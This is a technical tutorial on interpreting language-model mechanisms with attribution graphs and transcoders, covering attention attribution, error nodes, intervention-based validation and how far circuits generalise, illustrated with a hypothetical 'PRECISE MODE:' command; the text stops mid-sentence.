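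Suppose that "PRECISE MODE:" makes a head attend more to "capital" and less to "Australia", which changes the model's answer from "Sydney" to "Canberra". Comparing the two graphs would show stronger edges from the "capital" features and weaker ones from the "Australia" features, and might show no edge from any feature for precision. An experimenter could conclude that the command has nothing to do with precision, or that it "activates the capital-city circuit". The graphs would not support either conclusion over the correct one, which is that the command changed where the head attends.

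If the experimenter has recorded activations and weights separately and only the weights have changed, the command may work through attention. Comparing the attention patterns directly would show which heads changed, but not what made them change.

### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues developed a remedy that Anthropic published four months after the original graphs. It relies on the fact that a head's attention score, before the softmax, is a product of the vectors at two positions. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over *pairs* of features, one from the position that attends (the query side) and one from the position it may attend to (the key side). They call this decomposition *QK attribution*:

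score(t, s) = x(t)ᵀ · W_QK · x(s)

= sum over i and j of [ a_i(t) · a_j(s) · ( f_iᵀ · W_QK · f_j ) ] + terms for biases and errors

Here a_i(t) is the activation of feature i at position t, and f_i is the vector that the feature contributes to the residual stream. (The scaling by √d is left out.)

As an invented example, take a head at the last token of the French prompt and its score for "petit":

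| Query-side feature | Key-side feature | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite (2.0) | Adjective (1.5) | 2.0 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 |
| Opposite (2.0) | Size (1.0) | 2.0 × 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| French (1.0) | Adjective (1.5) | 1.0 × 1.5 × 0.0 = 0.0 |
| French (1.0) | Size (1.0) | 1.0 × 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Biases and errors | | 0.3 |
| Total | | 3.0 |

The pair "opposite" and "adjective" supplies 80% of the score. The instruction now has a visible role: it makes this head attend to adjectives.

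The experimenter also needs to know which heads matter for a given edge in the graph. Kamath and colleagues calculate a *head loading*, the part of the edge that passes through each head h:

loading(h) = a_s · a_t · ( v_tᵀ · W_OV(h) · v_s ) · weight_h(t, s)

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target features, v_s and v_t are their vectors, and the last factor is head h's attention from the target's position to the source's.

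This is hard to calculate for the original graphs, because an edge there can skip many layers and pass through a different head in each. If each layer has 16 heads and the signal can also bypass them all, there are 17⁵ routes through five layers, or about 1.4 million. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers, so that no edge passes through more than one head in succession. However, the steps through the MLPs, which are linear with transcoders, become nonlinear. An edge through an MLP may therefore be valid only very close to the prompt under study. They also tried two ways of replacing or decomposing the attention layers' outputs, but errors built up from layer to layer and dominated the graphs.

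Kamath and colleagues returned to the French prompt with the new method. A limited set of attention heads carried the step from "small" to "large". Features for "opposite" on the query side and features for adjectives on the key side contributed to these heads' attention. When they suppressed the "opposite" features on the query side, the prediction of "large" in French fell sharply, and the model began to predict "petit" and similar words such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the adjective features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

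This fills the gap in the original graph and changes how we should read the earlier swap of antonyms for synonyms. Removing the "opposite" signal from these heads produces synonyms even when no synonym features are added. So when Lindsey and colleagues both suppressed the antonym features and added synonym features, the suppression alone may have caused part of the result. An experimenter could test this by suppressing the antonym features without adding anything and measuring how often a synonym appears.

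Lindsey and colleagues had suspected that "opposite heads" reverse a word's meaning as they copy it. An earlier forum post, *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, had proposed something similar after examining the matrices of such heads. The post suggests that the heads reverse certain directions in the space of word meanings and leave others alone, so that "north" becomes "south" but remains a point of the compass. An attempt to manipulate those directions was inconclusive. QK attribution explains why a head attends to "petit", but not how the head's OV part turns "small" into "large".

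For the multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads tend to attend to positions with "correct answer" features, and more strongly when features at the last token indicate that a multiple-choice answer comes next. They tested this mechanism by suppressing the "correct answer" features at option B and adding them at option A or C, and report that the results supported it.

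A context can therefore strengthen a tendency that the heads already have. If "PRECISE MODE:" works like this, its contribution to the score might be quite small compared with what the heads contribute under any prompt. The experimenter should compare QK attributions under the command with those under "ANSWER THE QUESTION:", just as they would compare the edges of two ordinary graphs.

### What the attention method leaves open

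A head divides a fixed amount of attention among all the tokens, so its attention to one token also depends on the scores of the others. Suppose that "petit" has a score of 3.0 and the only rival token also has 3.0. Each gets half of the attention. If an instruction lowers the rival's score to 1.0, the share for "petit" rises to

e³ / (e³ + e¹) = 0.88

although its own score, and every pair of features that contributes to it, stays the same. The method does provide attributions for the rival token, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way of finding the important rivals, so someone has to look through them by hand. Luger and colleagues note that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" just by giving A a higher score. Because they examined one pair of tokens at a time, they would have missed any such rule.

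Attention scores can also depend on position in ways that the features don't capture. A head often responds to several independent pairs of features. Given "Aunt Mary Sue" followed later by "Aunt Mary", the heads that help to produce "Sue" match "Mary" with "the token after Mary", and separately match two features for the names of aunts and uncles. A researcher who lists only the largest pair will describe only part of what the head does.

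Labeling heads is another problem. When Luger and colleagues examined the multiple-choice head on ordinary text, none of the examples with the strongest activity were multiple-choice questions. The head was also active when the model was classifying sentiment or following a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, its OV part copied content from a position that other features had marked as relevant, but those features differed from case to case.

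Luger and colleagues then checked where the head's key weights map the "correct answer" feature. The weights map it close to other features for relevant content, although the same features are nearly at right angles in the residual stream. Their best guess is that the head has one general job, helping the model repeat whatever it's about to mention, but they can't describe this job precisely enough to test it. "Precision head" would therefore be a bad name for this head, even if a graph for "PRECISE MODE:" led to it.

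Researchers can break MLP layers into sparse features, if imperfectly, but they have no accepted way to do the same for attention layers. Luger and colleagues leave the system prompt's role in guiding a long conversation to future work, so the method doesn't yet extend to what most people use commands for.

Several groups are working on alternatives. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the space in which a head compares queries and keys into a few interpretable components, which produce a high score when they line up. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. To account for 90% of the attribution, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens than the original. In one example, five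 heads accounted for 80%, compared with more than forty in the original. However, the extra training produces a different model, and a command may not work the same way in it.

A team at Fudan University replaced the attention layers of Qwen3-1.7B as well as its MLPs, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers the resulting graphs. Attention has its own nodes in these graphs, and each one lists the pairs of features that explain why it attends from one position to another. A graph of /no_think could therefore include the command's effect on attention. But the replacement learns its own attention patterns, so its attention too may work differently from the original model's. Luger and colleagues add that methods of this type can split one behaviour, such as copying a repeated word, across many learned features.

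These extensions aren't yet standard. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still fixes the attention patterns, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, lists attention routing as unexplained by cross-layer transcoder graphs. Readers of a new graph should check how it handles attention before concluding anything from a missing edge.

### Error nodes

Kamath and colleagues explained why the model attended to option B, but they couldn't explain how it recognised 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features seemed to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of the war, but error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

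In another case, someone asked Haiku for a program that searches for passwords, using scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. The transcoder's training data probably contained very little text like this. Invented commands full of dots, slashes and curly brackets might cause the same problem, making the graph least informative at the tokens under study.

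Error nodes are also a common obstacle with more ordinary prompts. In the joint report on circuit research, Lindsey and colleagues say that in many cases there are too many of them to trace the important circuits. Better transcoders help only gradually. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports the best scores of four designs over 100 prompts, but they exceed those of a per-layer design by only 0.04 for replacement and 0.008 for completeness.

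The error nodes matter to the analysis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an earlier kind of feature graph in which removing them severely disrupted the model. If the features explain only part of the difference between two prompts and error nodes account for the rest, the experimenter has found a contribution to the command's effect, but the error nodes may contain the larger part of the mechanism.

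### Features that are missing because something switched them off

Haiku correctly answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer for Michael Batkin, an invented person. Lindsey and colleagues found that this refusal is more of a default than a reaction to an unfamiliar name. Features for "can't answer" receive input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, so they tend to be active unless something suppresses them. Features for unfamiliar names add to that input. With Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress both the "can't answer" features and the unfamiliar-name features.

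A normal graph for the Jordan prompt would show how "Michael Jordan" and "sport" lead to "Basketball". It would leave out the "can't answer" features where they are inactive, even though the model can answer only because they are suppressed. Comparing the Jordan prompt with the Batkin prompt revealed these features.

Lindsey and colleagues' interventions mostly supported the account. When they strengthened the features for known answers in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be strong. The researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

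A command might improve accuracy by suppressing a feature that promotes the most obvious answer. On its own, the graph for "PRECISE MODE:" would then show the model answering "Canberra", but not what made "Sydney" less likely.

Suppression can also happen in two stages. In English, the features for an opening quotation mark have only weak and mixed direct effects on "say large", but they promote "large" overall by suppressing other features that would suppress it. Someone who looked only for positive edges from an instruction to an answer would miss this kind of path.

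### Supernodes and labels

A simplified diagram such as the one for "opposite" depends on people deciding which features belong together. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the results of the interventions, so they couldn't adjust a group until it worked, but this doesn't guarantee that the labels are right.

Researchers can check feature labels in arithmetic by plotting a feature's activity for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. With these plots, they found that they had mislabelled several features. For example, they had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" because the texts that activated it were usually followed by a 5, but it represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". That label describes the result of a calculation and the correct one describes its input, so the mistake would put the feature at the wrong step of the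 circuit. Nobody can list every possible context for a feature labelled "precision" or "careful answer", so mistakes there will be harder to find.

Labels can also be too broad. Researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say during" feature that was active in all of them, but each feature was active for only some. If an experimenter finds a "precision" feature for questions about capitals and a different one for questions about dates, the model may use two mechanisms, or the transcoder may have divided one mechanism between two features.

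The choice of sparse features can affect the whole account of a mechanism. The joint report uses addition as an example. Earlier research found evidence that models represent numbers on a helix-like shape and add them by something like rotation, but attribution graphs for addition show a table of separate features for different combinations of digits. The report suggests that transcoders may "shatter" geometric structures because they are trained to preserve information but not geometry. The graph may then show the right answer for each sum while obscuring the general rule.

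### A quarter of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. Even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The researchers call their published cases a biased sample and describe them as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in some context.

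The researchers tried to choose their cases before running the interventions, so the results shouldn't have affected which cases they chose. But they selected prompts with readable graphs, and in those prompts it's more likely that the important steps happen in the MLPs and that the transcoder has suitable features. It's often impossible to tell why a graph failed. For instance, they found features for a planned rhyming word in about half the poems they investigated. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

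This kind of selection can give a misleading picture of a command. Suppose that "PRECISE MODE:" changes the answer to 40 questions, half of them through features for precision and half by redirecting attention. Suppose also that the experimenter can make sense of 8 of the 20 graphs in the first half but only 2 of the 20 in the second:

| How the command works | Questions | Readable graphs |
|---|---|---|
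| Through features for precision | 20 | 8 |
| By redirecting attention | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 10 |

Suppose a command works through features for precision 50% of the time. An experimenter builds 40 graphs, of which a quarter are readable, as in the estimate for Haiku, and 8 of those 10 show the features. Publishing only the readable graphs would suggest that the command works through these features 80% of the time. The experimenter should therefore choose the questions before building any graphs, and report how many graphs were unreadable as well as how many were readable.

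## Checking the graph against the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which may not work the way the original does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that such a graph explains the original only if the replacement is faithful to it. Ameisen and colleagues treat an edge as a hypothesis, such as "feature A activates feature B, which makes token X more likely", and test it by changing A in the original model.

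### From an edge to a prediction

In the small example, "PRECISE MODE:" raises feature F1, which responds to requests for accuracy, from 0.5 to 2.0. F1 has a weight of 0.6 to G, which promotes less obvious answers. Suppose that each unit of G adds 2.0 to the logit difference between "Canberra" and "Sydney", and that this difference is 3.0 with the command. The graph then predicts what will happen if the experimenter leaves the command in the prompt but returns F1 to 0.5:

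change in G = (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.6 = −0.9

change in logit difference = −0.9 × 2.0 = −1.8

The difference should fall from 3.0 to 1.2. Raising F1 to 2.0 under "ANSWER THE QUESTION:" should have the opposite effect.

This change is hard to make in the original model because a cross-layer feature writes to many layers. Adding F1's vectors at each layer as the model runs could count its effect twice, since one layer's output may already respond to the vector added at the previous layer. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with *constrained patching*. They compute the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold the outputs at those values, and let the later layers run normally. They also keep the attention patterns from the undisturbed run.

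With attention fixed, F1's direct effect on G comes from multiplying fixed numbers, so suppressing F1 is almost guaranteed to weaken G. An experimenter who reports only that result has mostly confirmed the arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues say that the direct effect comes "for free" and that the real test is what happens further on, which here means the fall in the logit difference.

A graph can also be used to predict what should *not* change. In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path runs from "sport" and another from the name. Suppressing either path made "basketball" much less likely but had a smaller effect on the other path's features, as expected if the two paths run in parallel.

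More exact predictions are more likely to fail. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 but kept the right tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should give 92 (from 6 + 6), but the model answered 91. This result is consistent with a separate path for the last digit, but not with the explanation that the model replaces the suppressed digit with a copy of the other one.

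### Matched random features

As with patches, the experimenter needs to compare the result with the effect of an equally large change to unrelated features. Birardi and Paulo ran this comparison on 2,450 pairs of US states. For each pair, they suppressed the features for one state, amplified those for the other, and checked whether Gemma-2-2B switched to the other state's capital.

The researchers used two controls. The first was a random set of features from outside all the relevant groups, with as many in each layer as the labelled set. The second was the most influential features in the graph, whatever their labels, added until their total influence matched that of the labelled set. The labelled features redirected the answer in 72.8% of pairs, the random ones in 0.7% and the influential ones in 4.2%. On other subjects, the labelled features succeeded in 77.8% of pairs for book authors,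 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters. The random features never exceeded 7.6%.

In three of the four subjects, the random features suppressed the original answer *more* than the labelled ones did, but they didn't lead the model to any particular new answer. If the experimenter predicts only that suppressing F1 makes "Canberra" less likely, random features may well pass the same test. A better test is to predict a shift towards "Sydney" and check that the two cities together keep most of the probability.

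The 72.8% figure measures how often at least one setting worked, not how often a prediction made in advance came true. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of feature groups, and if the default strength failed, they searched for one that worked. The random controls also got a search over strengths, and three attempts each, so the gap between the two success rates is convincing.

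Birardi and Paulo also let attention change during the intervention. An experimenter testing "PRECISE MODE:" should probably run the intervention with attention fixed, to test the graph under its own assumptions, and again with attention free to change, to see whether the effect persists when the model runs normally. A large gap between the results would suggest that attention contributes something the graph leaves out.

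### The 2025 validation numbers

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well their graphs predict the effects of interventions in general. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph and recorded how much the later features changed, relative to their normal activation. These changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown by the graph, where 1 would mean that both ranked everything in the same order. A feature's influence through all paths also predicted its effect on the model's output better than its direct edges or activation strength did.

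This is good evidence that features with a lot of influence in the graph tend to matter in the model. The comparison doesn't test sign, because influence is unsigned and the researchers took absolute values of the changes. If a graph showed F1 promoting G and the intervention showed F1 suppressing it, the pair could still count as agreement. Some of the correlation probably comes from direct effects that the method nearly guarantees.

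A harder test is to disturb the original and the local replacement model in the same way and compare what happens later. In the 18-layer model, one layer after the disturbance, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised error of about 0.4. The error is the squared difference between the two changes, divided by the squared size of the original model's change. If the replacement's change is r times as large as the original's,

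error = 1 + r² − 2r × cosine

With r = 1 and a cosine of 0.8, this gives 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4. So at this distance, the replacement model may get the size of a change about right while pointing 37 degrees away from the true direction. (This is a rough reading, since both figures are averages.)

The discrepancies compound over further layers, gradually in direction but sometimes severely in size. Larger transcoders were slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, although they reconstruct activations better. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the normalisation steps are responsible, because the original model rescales the residual stream after a disturbance, whereas the local replacement model keeps the scaling it recorded before.

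*DifFRACT* (2026) reports comparable results for FLUX.1, an image-generation model. Its test was to remove one feature at a time in the unmodified model and remeasure every other feature in the graph. Doing this in the replacement model would only have checked the graph against itself. The 86 target features came from the paper's own case studies, so they may be easier than average.

These numbers support a claim like "F1 strengthens G two layers later" much better than a claim about a six-step chain from the word "PRECISE" to "Canberra". They don't cast doubt on an effect measured in the original model. If resetting F1 there makes the model answer "Sydney", errors in the transcoder don't change that result. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes this point about the Dallas prompt, where the original model produced "Sacramento". A bad substitute model would tend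 to predict effects that then fail to appear. The route by which the effect occurs remains uncertain, and for a long chain the experimenter has to test each link separately.

### Choices that weaken a confirmation

Ameisen and colleagues call their validation "very coarse". They usually changed whole supernodes, chose the layers where the change had the largest effect, and checked whether other features and the output moved in the right direction. Each of these choices makes the test easier for a graph to pass.

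The choice of layer can bias this check. Suppose suppressing F1 has no effect on the answer, but each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. An experimenter who tries 18 independent settings and reports the largest effect will find one of about 0.55 on average. The real bias is smaller because neighbouring layers give similar results, but it always favours the graph. The remedy is again to choose the layers on separate questions, or at least to choose layers for the random features in the same way.

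It is harder to choose how strongly to change a feature. Setting it to zero often has too little effect, so Ameisen and colleagues set many features to a negative multiple of their normal value. In the "DAG" acronym example, reversing the feature for "say a word with A second" had only a minor effect on the answer, and they had to go to −5 times its normal activation to see it. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, which is plausible when several features have similar effects. But these features are never negative in normal use, and a strong enough intervention can also work through pathways that the model doesn't normally use, as with the patches discussed earlier. The antonym swaps had the same weakness, since they needed about four times the natural activation.

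For a command, the natural strength to use is the feature's value under the neutral instruction. That is why the prediction above involves returning F1 to 0.5 instead of removing it. If this has no visible effect, the experimenter can increase the strength step by step and publish the whole curve. An effect that appears only at −5 shows that F1 *can* influence the answer, but not that the command relies on it.

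When a supernode groups six features under one label, one feature may produce the whole effect while the label describes the other five. Changing each feature alone, and then all of them except one, would reveal this. Some features will have no measurable effect when changed alone because the others compensate, so both tests are useful.

Checking only the direction of the change is the most lenient test. A fall of 0.1 in the logit difference would pass even though the graph implies a fall of 1.8, and a meaningless graph would pass half the time. The experimenter should write down a range beforehand, such as a fall of between 1.0 and 2.6. Predicted sizes become unreliable over many layers, so for a long path it may be fairer to test only the order of the effects, such as whether resetting F1 has a larger effect than resetting a feature with less influence.

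### How a transcoder can match activations and misdescribe the computation

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, showed how a transcoder can come to match a model's outputs by a different calculation. The original model in this example takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, handling each number in a list separately. A transcoder trained on varied data learns these separate calculations. Olah then repeated one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), throughout the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that detected p and produced the whole answer at once, although the original model handles each number in p separately, as it does for any other list.

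Suppose the feature's value is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and it writes that value to each of the first three outputs. On p it gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If x₁ drops to 0.9, the original returns (0.9, 1, 1), but this feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). A graph for p would show all three inputs contributing to each output, although each output depends on only one of them in the original.

The transcoder memorises p because its training rewards sparsity, and memorising p takes one active feature instead of the three needed to represent it faithfully. Olah found that memorisation depended on the combination of repetition and sparsity pressure. Training the transcoder to respond to small input changes as the original model does (matching their *Jacobians*) mostly removed the problem in this example. Olah describes the work as preliminary, but it's a reason for caution with stock phrases. A system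 prompt that occurs thousands of times in a transcoder's training data could get its own feature even if the model processes it word by word.

### A circuit that loses its middle step

Cross-layer transcoders can also go wrong by skipping steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this with a small network whose circuit is known, because the researchers set its weights by hand. It has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true if a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer compares the inputs in each pair:

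e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1. If only one pair differs, the sum in the brackets is 0, and so is i.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Instead, eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them detected the four inputs for which the answer is true, and each wrote both the correct values of e to h and the final i. The original model computes e to h from the inputs and then i from e to h, whereas the transcoder computes all of them directly from the inputs. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network kept the middle step, since its first-layer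 features can't write to the second layer's output.

The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut. Each active feature adds tanh(c · ‖dec‖ · a) to the penalty, where ‖dec‖ is the combined norm of everything the feature writes. Suppose that c · a is 2 and that writing to one layer takes a norm of 1. A feature that writes to two layers then has a combined norm of √(1² + 1²) = √2.

| Solution | Penalty |
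|---|---|
| One feature writing to one layer | tanh(2) = 0.964 |
| One feature writing to two layers | tanh(2.83) = 0.993 |
| Two features, each writing to one layer | 2 × tanh(2) = 1.928 |

The penalty for activating another feature is 0.964, which is 33 times the penalty of 0.029 for writing to another layer. If a shortcut and a faithful description reconstruct the activations equally well, training will tend to produce the shortcut.

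The obvious way to test the edge from a lookup feature to i is to suppress that feature in the original network's first layer, but this doesn't expose the mistake. It removes e and g, so the second layer computes ReLU(0 − 1) = 0 and i disappears, as the graph predicts. To find the mistake, the experimenter would have to set e alone to 0 after the first layer. The original network then gives i = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, while the graph predicts that i stays at 1. Someone working from the graph would have no reason to try this test, because the graph shows no connection between e and i.

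A lookup table can easily cover a network with only 16 possible inputs, but a language model has far too many inputs to memorise. The study's evidence from real models is suggestive, though. In GPT-2, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the active features of per-layer transcoders were spread evenly across layers.

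The two types also led to different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B recites the MIT software licence, which lets users "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies. In the per-layer graph, features for "sell" combine with general features for lists of present-tense verbs. When the researchers suppressed the verb features, the model wrote "selling" instead, both in the MIT licence and in one they had made up. They found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph, where the recitation looked like pure memorisation. Because the intervention also worked on new text, the verb features probably reflect a real mechanism in the model. But the researchers accept that without a known circuit to compare against, they can't rule out that some of the structure is an artefact of the per-layer transcoder.

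The Copenhagen prompt raises the same question, because the Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other only in its per-layer graph. Suppressing the Denmark features in the middle layers of the original model could settle the question. The later Copenhagen signal should weaken if the model relies on this mutual strengthening, and hardly change if the cross-layer graph is right.

"PRECISE MODE:" might well work in several steps, for instance by activating features that represent doubt about the obvious answer, which then lead to a different one. A cross-layer graph could show a direct edge from the command to "say Canberra" and omit the doubt features. It's worth building a per-layer graph of the same prompt and testing any intermediate features that appear in only one of the two graphs.

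### Goodfire's test on a known mechanism

One way to judge a method is to try it where other methods have already found much of the answer. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and found MLP neurons that make years after the starting year more likely and earlier years less likely. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes training a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features on the same model and building an attribution graph for that sentence.

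The most influential features did promote larger numbers. One in layer 8 promoted numbers above about 12 and was usually active just before the larger years in texts full of dates, including one written in Roman numerals. It is encouraging that the method found such features without the original study's elaborate experiments.

The match was only partial. The layer 8 feature promoted roughly the same years regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Other features were extremely narrow, including one that contributed only when the starting year was 11. One of the stronger features, unlike anything the 2023 study had found, promoted even numbers after odd ones. It was also active on the "and" in "pros and cons", and Goodfire suggests that it represents opposites in general.

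Goodfire selected its features from a single prompt, whereas the earlier study combined many, which may explain some of the clutter. Goodfire also measured how strongly each feature points towards each year, but didn't suppress any features in the original model. The result shows that the method finds relevant features for a task that depends heavily on MLPs. We still don't know whether GPT-2 uses the even-number feature to choose a year.

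The method has also replicated fairly well. According to the joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, several groups rebuilt it and reproduced many of the original findings, though some pieces were missing and nobody could interpret some of the components.

### When several circuits pass the test

Even if the graph for "PRECISE MODE:" passes every test, a different circuit might pass too. In the tiny XOR network described at the start, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each compute the right answer on their own. They judged those circuits only by output, so interventions might rule some of them out.

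The researchers also started with a candidate algorithm, an arrangement of logic gates, and searched the network for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. A location counted only if replacing its value with the one from another input always changed the output as it would in the algorithm. With just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 locations that passed, including some for each algorithm. Perfect intervention results therefore did not establish which algorithm the network computes or where it computes it.

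As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect locations rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect location. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Choosing the simplest circuit doesn't solve this. In the networks Méloux and colleagues studied, simplicity didn't single out one explanation. They also question whether we should dismiss an entirely different algorithm because it needs one more node.

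*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) replies that there is a unique explanation, which is the computation the network actually carries out. An explanation has to follow the steps of that computation, not just produce the same outputs. This is a fair answer to the claim that there is nothing to discover, because many of the 85 circuits work only after someone deletes the rest of the network, which never happens in normal use. But knowing that a right explanation exists doesn't give us a test for identifying it.

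Stricter tests would help more. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring that an explanation account for all of the network's internal states, and that experiments show that anything it leaves out doesn't matter. The lookup-table transcoder would fail this test because it leaves out the neuron that computes i, and removing that neuron breaks the network. Nobody can check everything a graph omits in a language model with billions of weights, but an experimenter could check a random sample.

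Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test supports a broader claim only if it rules out explanations that would pass the same test but fail at the real goal. This is their answer to the pragmatic view that a circuit only needs to predict and control behaviour. If two circuits for "PRECISE MODE:" give the same predictions about capital cities but different ones about dates, someone who wants to use the command for dates needs to know which circuit is right.

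*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether rival circuits are the same mechanism described in different ways. It varied seven choices that an analyst has to make, using only options that an expert could defend, and the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. A published circuit therefore depends partly on its author's choices, and the author should repeat the analysis with a few other defensible options.

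The experimenter can look for the most plausible rival explanation and find an intervention for which it and the graph predict different results. Suppose F1 could raise the logit difference through G, as the graph shows, or by redirecting attention, with the change in G as a side effect. Both explanations predict that resetting F1 will bring the model closer to "Sydney". So the experimenter resets F1 again while holding G at its original value and letting attention change. The fall of 1.8 should almost disappear if F1 works through G, but mostly remain if it works through attention.

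## Finding how far the link holds across wordings, prompts and models

Suppose the graph for "PRECISE MODE: The capital of Australia is" has passed every test so far, and feature F1 helps the model answer "Canberra". That result covers one question, in one wording, at one output token, but the user's claim was about factual questions in general. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) noted in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers typically find a circuit with one narrow prompt format, so it is unclear whether the model uses the same circuit when the format changes.

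The experimenter can test how far the link holds by varying one thing at a time: the wording of the command, the wording of the question, its subject, the length of the prompt and finally the model. They should freeze the circuit before they start. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) looked for circuits that handle ordered sets such as weekdays, months and musical notes. In a Qwen model, all seven circuits met a preset criterion on the prompts used to select them, but only three scored above 0.80 on held-out prompts.

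### Writing the test prompts

*Beyond Patching* (2026) is a good example of how to reword questions. It uses five paraphrases per item or template, made by changes such as replacing "What is brown?" with "Which item is brown?" or reordering clauses. A list of forbidden words keeps the paraphrases from giving away the answer. For sentences about people's professions, the list contains all 22 possible answers and more than 60 related words.

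Questions used to test "PRECISE MODE:" should not contain words such as "exactly", "correct" and "careful", which might activate the same features without the command. The experimenter should reword the command separately from the questions, for instance as "Answer accurately:" or "precise mode:" in lower case. If both change at once and the circuit changes too, nobody can tell which rewording was responsible.

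### A rule for calling two circuits the same

A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of shared parts divided by the number of parts in either circuit:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two circuits have 20 heads each and share 12, the index is 12 / 28, or 0.43. Whether that is high depends on what the experimenter compares it with.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how much circuits overlap in models that rate text. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by 65 to 80%, circuits for different but related rating tasks by 24 to 49%, and random circuits by at most 5%. Rewording the instruction changed a circuit about as much as switching to the other half of the data. Renaming the prompt's field labels as well lowered the overlap by another 10 to 25 points, in the worst case to about the level of a different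 task. "PRECISE MODE:" looks more like a field label than a sentence, so its exact form might matter more than the wording of an ordinary instruction.

The comparison with other tasks is essential. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, including addition and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of components with the largest estimated effects. A task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of its examples. They repeated this with single MLP neurons in place of whole heads and MLPs:

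| | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs look very stable, largely because every task uses the same parts. Pairs of circuits from different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. Neuron circuits were much more task-specific but varied from one example to the next, and sparse features in Gemma-2-2B showed the same pattern.

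If the experimenter compares heads and MLPs, "PRECISE MODE:" and "CHEERFUL MODE:" will each probably seem to use the same circuit on every question. If they compare features, the overlap may be low even where the mechanism is the same. All the circuits in a comparison should also come from one method, because when Li and Subramani used two ways of estimating effects on the same task, the resulting circuits had an overlap index of only 0.23.

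Because overlap is so hard to interpret alone, the rule should also include an intervention:

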